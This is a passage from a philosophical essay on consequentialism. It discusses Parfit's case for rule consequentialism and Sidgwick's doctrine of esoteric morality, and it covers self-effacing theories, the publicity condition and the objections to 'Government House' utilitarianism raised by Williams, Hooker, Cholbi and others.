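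Railton had a similar objection to rule consequentialism. The rules that would be best if people generally accepted them may not be the ones people do accept. A rule against owning weapons might be best if everyone accepted it but disastrous for a country that followed it alone. He thought following the best rules whatever happens was no more plausible than doing justice though the heavens fall.

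Parfit eventually came to prefer rule consequentialism. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, explains that the third volume of *On What Matters*, published the week Parfit died, gives three arguments for this preference. The first is that the rules with the best results seem to be those of an improved common-sense morality, so rule consequentialism and that morality support each other. Rule consequentialism would then agree with most people's judgements about particular acts and give a single explanation of them. This is an advantage over a theory that condemns Clare, provided we trust those judgements more than the idea that it can't be wrong to do what is best.

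The second argument concerns pollution and other harms that many people cause together. One person's contribution may make no perceptible difference to anyone, and Parfit came to think that such acts are wrong because the best rules would forbid them. Hooker, a rule consequentialist, endorses this argument. Chappell replies that Parfit had shown in 1984 why it is unnecessary. A tiny harm to each of very many people can add up to a serious harm, and if all the contributions together do more harm than good, so does the average contribution.

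Parfit's third argument starts from the claim that what matters most is how well things go. He argues that things would go best if people had the best motives and tried to follow the best rules, so people ought to do so. An act consequentialist can accept much of this, including that Juan ought to have his devotion and that most people ought to try to keep their promises. It doesn't follow that every act these dispositions produce is right, as Parfit had shown with My Moral Corruption. Chappell makes the same point about rules, whose benefits may come from cases other than the one at hand.

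Hooker also doubts the second step of the argument, because Parfit compared only two populations, one in which most people are pure act consequentialists and one in which most accept the rules of an improved common-sense morality. A mixture might do better than either, and Parfit had suggested in 1984 that a few people should perhaps become pure do-gooders. He later ruled this out because he thought that moral truths are the same for everyone, so everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs. Hooker finds this surprising, since Parfit had done more than most to separate the question of which moral beliefs are true from the question of which ones people ought to have.

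## Moral theories that some people should not believe: Sidgwick's secrecy and Parfit's self-effacing theories

Juan and Clare can still believe consequentialism while they act out of love. But believing the theory might itself make outcomes worse, and a consequentialist would then have reason to stop some people from believing it. Sidgwick accepted this conclusion after thinking about exceptions to moral rules that are harmless only while rare.

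People can discuss some of these exceptions openly. It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but anyone can safely choose to stay single, because most people will want to marry whatever they think of celibacy. People's reluctance to lie, however, depends on their belief that lying is wrong, and Sidgwick expected this reluctance to fade if everyone agreed that a man may lie as long as enough others tell the truth. So a utilitarian who relies on other people's honesty to make his own lie harmless cannot safely tell them that he is doing this.

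### What Sidgwick allowed

Sidgwick drew four conclusions about secrecy. The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended them and gave an example of each in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013).

Sidgwick thought it could be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer apply this to charity. On a consequentialist view, well-off people may have to give away everything they can do without. If philosophers announced this, few people would comply and some might become cynical about morality. A public standard of 10% of income might raise far more. If so, a consequentialist should promote 10% in public, give more himself, and privately advise a friend to give more if he knows she could live up to it.

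It may also be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. In one example, an officer trains a hand-picked few to break terrorists psychologically under interrogation. He orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because he cannot trust them to use such methods only when necessary. De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether anyone could in fact be trained to show such restraint.

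Sidgwick added that secrecy can make it right to do what would be wrong "in the face of the world". For example, a general might secretly spare a deserter who has two small children and faces mandatory life imprisonment. He might give the man duties behind the lines and have the records destroyed. The children would keep their father, and the army would be no weaker as long as other soldiers never learned that fathers can desert unpunished.

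Finally, if secrecy is perfect, it may be right to do something that would be wrong to recommend even in private. In de Lazari-Radek and Singer's version of the organ case, a surgeon who expects a difficult brain operation to succeed could instead kill the patient during it, without arousing suspicion, and use his organs to save four others. They accept that killing him would be right if the surgeon knew that nobody would find out and that he would never be tempted to repeat it in a riskier case. Real surgeons never know this, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it is probably best to tell every surgeon, in private as well as in public, never to consider such a killing.

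Keeping an act secret differs from keeping a moral principle secret. Doctors keep patients' records confidential under a rule that everyone knows and most people approve of. The general has to hide both the pardon and the rule that he thinks makes it right, because soldiers with children might desert if they knew that generals sometimes spare fathers.

Sidgwick concluded that the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient "should itself be kept esoteric". He thought a utilitarian should want most people to keep the common opinion that secrecy cannot make a bad act good. Disapproval cannot restrain people whose wrongdoing is hidden, and concealment damages their habit of telling the truth.

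Sidgwick nevertheless published the doctrine in a book that went through several editions in his lifetime. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because he added that it might be desirable for common sense to reject the doctrine if it proved hard to conceal. He also remarked in a footnote that people often think it wrong to express disturbing religious or political opinions in speeches but legitimate to publish them in books.

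A utilitarian may even want other people to condemn an act that he thinks right. Most people believe that rebellions are sometimes justified, but also that governments should always resist them and severely punish the ringleaders if the rebellion fails, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Sidgwick thought governments could not be so severe unless the public believed the rebels had done wrong, and had not just misjudged their chances. He regarded such conflicts of opinion as an evil, though perhaps a necessary one in existing societies. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could expect others to act on different principles from his own, and the paradoxes would vanish.

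### Esoteric and self-effacing theories

A morality is esoteric if some of the people it applies to should not know or believe it, because their doing so would make outcomes worse. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory instead. As Eggleston points out, every self-effacing theory is also esoteric, since a theory that nobody should believe is one that some people should not believe. But an esoteric theory need not be self-effacing. Sidgwick, for example, wanted an enlightened few to go on believing utilitarianism.

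Hare's two levels do not make his theory esoteric. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) contrasts esoteric theories with indirect ones, which everyone may believe but which people should not use for most decisions. Hare's utilitarian can know why he has his principles, even if he rarely thinks about it.

Parfit asked whether cases like Clare's might make consequentialism self-effacing. Clare thinks that saving her child is wrong, but she does not think she is a bad person. People who often judged themselves this way might stop taking morality seriously. If so, it could be better for them to believe that acts such as stealing are wrong in themselves, and to feel remorse whenever they steal. Parfit doubted this, but he worked out what would follow if it were true.

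The replacement would differ from common-sense morality as it stands. Parfit thought that the morality with the best effects might require people in rich countries to give away a quarter or even half of their incomes, at a time when they gave less than 1%. People could not adopt this morality simply by deciding to, because the good effects of a belief are not evidence that it is true. Parfit imagined that everyone might undergo hypnosis and bring up the next generation differently. They would have to forget why they had done this and hide the process from future historians.

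The forgetting would be dangerous. Suppose the world later changes so that the new morality makes a nuclear war more likely. A consequentialist would see this as a reason to revise it, but by then there would be no consequentialists. Everyone would think the morality was true, and would not give it up because of its effects. Parfit may have exaggerated the danger, since ordinary morality also gives people reason to prevent a nuclear war. But they might not suspect that their moral beliefs were making one more likely.

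Parfit concluded that consequentialism could be at most partly self-effacing. Even if most people should believe something else, a few should go on believing consequentialism and preserve convincing evidence of how the others came to hold their beliefs. They would reveal this evidence only if the new morality became disastrous. People who learned that they had deceived themselves would then lose confidence in that morality.

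An invented example shows why the few matter. Suppose that replacing consequentialism would produce a gain of 100 units but a 20% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. The expected result would be a loss of 100. If the few could prevent three-quarters of such disasters, the chance would fall to 5% and the expected result would be a gain of 50. But they would have to recognise the disaster in time, and other people would have to believe them.

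Bernard Williams objected that if consequentialism were wholly self-effacing, it would cease to be effective. Parfit replied that it would still have an effect, because people would hold their new beliefs as a result of having once accepted it. This is a good answer as long as those beliefs remain the best ones to have. Parfit's own argument shows that if other beliefs later became better, nobody would have the consequentialist's reason to adopt them.

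### Whether such a theory could still be true

Parfit thought that a moral theory could be true even if nobody should believe it. He imagined that Satan exists and God does not. Satan cannot change which moral theory is best, but he ensures that believing it has bad effects by the theory's own standard. For example, if the best theory forbids people to deceive or coerce each other, Satan makes those who believe it more deceitful and coercive, despite their intentions. It would be better if people believed something else, but Satan's interference does not show that the theory is false.

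Railton used a similar example, in which an all-knowing demon punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality, on which they may act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton counted this in consequentialism's favour, because it separates whether a theory is true from whether people should accept it. Philosophers generally recognise this distinction in other subjects. If a demon punished everyone who believed that the Earth goes round the Sun, people would have an excellent reason to believe something else, but the original belief would still be true.

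The comparison with astronomy assumes that moral truths do not depend on what people accept, and Parfit admitted that this might be mistaken. Some philosophers think morality is a social product, made up of rules that people accept or would accept in ideal conditions. On such a view, a true moral theory may have to meet the publicity condition, which requires that everyone could accept the theory and openly acknowledge it. Parfit left the question open and said that if consequentialism was not self-effacing, as he believed, the question did not matter. But he had allowed that consequentialism might be partly self-effacing. A theory that most people ought not to believe fails the publicity condition even if a few people should keep it alive, so the question still matters.

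### The publicity condition

The American philosopher John Rawls made the condition prominent in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their society, aware that everyone would know those principles. Eggleston distinguishes Rawls's version of the condition from two weaker ones. The weakest excludes only self-effacing theories, and the other excludes all esoteric theories. Rawls's version also requires people's acceptance of the principles to be public knowledge. A principle that everyone followed without realising that everyone else did too would satisfy the ban on esoteric theories but not Rawls's version.

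Some philosophers think that morality is public by definition. Kurt Baier called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms. Samuel Scheffler answered that, if we accept such a definition, we can ask whether consequentialist principles are better than moral ones. Rawls said only that the requirement that morality be public seems reasonable, without relying on a definition. As Scheffler pointed out, a consequentialist can reply that it does not seem reasonable to him.

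Eggleston argues that even the weakest version of the publicity condition begs the question. People cannot decide to stop believing a theory the way they can decide not to steal a bicycle. If a theory requires them not to believe it, it must require someone to do something that would change their beliefs, such as altering what schools teach. Anyone who imposes the publicity condition assumes that nobody could ever have such a duty. Railton had also complained that the condition exempts the acts of adopting or spreading a moral theory from assessment by their consequences.

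Eggleston also argues that the condition would exclude nearly every moral theory. Suppose someone can prevent a disaster only by doing something that makes everyone stop believing a certain theory. If the theory includes even a modest duty to prevent disasters, it requires this act and so fails the condition. Kant's theory fails too, because it forbids lying even when the only alternative is to do something that makes all rational beings abandon the theory. A theory passes only if it makes preserving belief in itself more important than everything else, including honesty and human life.

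This is a strong argument against applying the condition to every imaginable case. But Eggleston's cases are bizarre, whereas Sidgwick thought utilitarians might have reasons for secrecy in his own society. Eggleston accepts that a version of the condition limited to the actual world might be useful for comparing theories. A critic can therefore excuse Kant's one imaginary exception and still object that consequentialists would resort to concealment too readily.

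Brad Hooker had rejected Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic and duplicitous, and thought it would be wrong even if it did the most good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that he could not reject it so categorically, because his own rule consequentialism requires people to prevent disasters, and this might sometimes require secrecy. Hooker responded in *Publicity in morality* (2010), where he defended the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding how people act and react, and so for justifying one's behaviour to others. He noted that, on the standard form of act consequentialism, the act with the best outcome might be one that other people should blame and even punish. Sidgwick had come close to saying this about rebels. The view is consistent, but a consequentialist who accepts it must sometimes do the right thing and keep his justification from the people who demand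 one.

### An objection from the people who bear the burdens

Cholbi thinks that consequentialists can answer most of the usual complaints. For example, it seems unfair to blame people for failing to meet a standard that others have hidden from them, but a consequentialist need not blame them. His own objection is that theorists cannot tell whether a moral theory's burdens are justified without consulting the people who would bear them. Every moral theory burdens some people and benefits others. How bad a burden is depends partly on how it feels, and outsiders cannot fully know what it is like to watch a companion die in combat or to give birth. Cholbi adds that the parts of a moral theory have to be justified together, so the whole theory must be open to public scrutiny.

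Consequentialists should accept part of this argument, since they cannot compare outcomes without knowing how people's lives go. It is less clear that they must also disclose their theory. A health service can ask patients how bad a disease is without explaining how it will use the answers to divide its budget. Cholbi wants people to judge both how heavy a burden is and whether it is acceptable. But someone who knows how heavy his burden is may still be wrong about whether other people's gains outweigh it. Cholbi allows that such testimony can be self-serving. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, finds ordinary moral demands excessive and fails to notice how much he demands of his clerk.

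### Government House and the enlightened few

Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" utilitarianism, comparing it to colonial rule, because under it an elite knows the true morality and manages a population that it does not trust with that knowledge. Parfit agreed that nobody could welcome this, but noted that Sidgwick regretted his conclusion without treating that regret as a reason to doubt it. Parfit added that the few people who kept the evidence in his own example would need no special status.

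De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that paternalism and deception are not always wrong, and point out that non-consequentialists sometimes accept them too. A Catholic textbook of medical ethics advised nurses to tell an anxious, feverish patient that his temperature was normal today, while silently adding that it was normal for someone in his condition. But once he recovers, this patient can still judge whether the nurse treated him well, whereas people whom an elite has misled about morality are less able to judge what the elite does to them.

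Someone who counts himself among the enlightened few may also be wrong about that. The case for firm rules depends largely on people's tendency to misjudge consequences in their own favour, and he may be making the same mistake about himself. If he acts in secret, nobody can correct him. In the earlier example of the 100 promises, breaking only the right 10 gains 50 units, but breaking all 100 loses 130. Letting people break promises whenever they considered themselves enlightened would therefore do more good than harm only if more than 72% of them were right about themselves.

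Sidgwick raised this point against his own doctrine. He warned that professions and sections of society that relax an ordinary moral rule have usually done so for their members' convenience, not for the good of the community. Hare makes a similar point in his joke about fallen archangels, and Railton's Juan says, "I don't trust people who think they are saints." De Lazari-Radek and Singer worry that telling surgeons they may kill one patient to save others would encourage the profession's tendency to arrogance. But a surgeon who reads their article will learn that there could be an exception and may believe his own case is one.

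Voiron and Puumala (2025) apply Sidgwick's idea to climate change, where people are strongly tempted to make exceptions for themselves. If one person's emissions make no difference, consequentialism does not condemn them, and the activities that cause them may do some good. A consequentialist might still want people to believe that their own emissions are wrong, because total emissions would fall if enough people believed it. The few who knew that their own emissions made no difference could then fly as often as they liked, like Brandt's Frenchman in his warm room. However, if Chappell is right that the average contribution does its share of the harm, this argument for secrecy fails.

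Secrecy also makes it harder to trust what consequentialists say in public. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspected that Singer had started recommending 10% because the real implications of utilitarianism put people off. He thought the article on secrecy confirmed this. But Singer has hardly hidden the doctrine. When the podcaster Joe Walker asked him about it in an interview excerpted in Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer recommended one of his own books, which has a chapter on the subject.

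Charity is still the least worrying of the four examples, because the private standard requires more of the people who know about it. Sidgwick observed that if a man gains by departing from accepted morality, others will almost certainly attribute it to selfishness, however plausible his utilitarian reasons. The man could usefully check his own reasoning by asking whether he gains from it. If he secretly gives away half his income, he may be mistaken about what is best, but he is probably not making excuses for selfishness.
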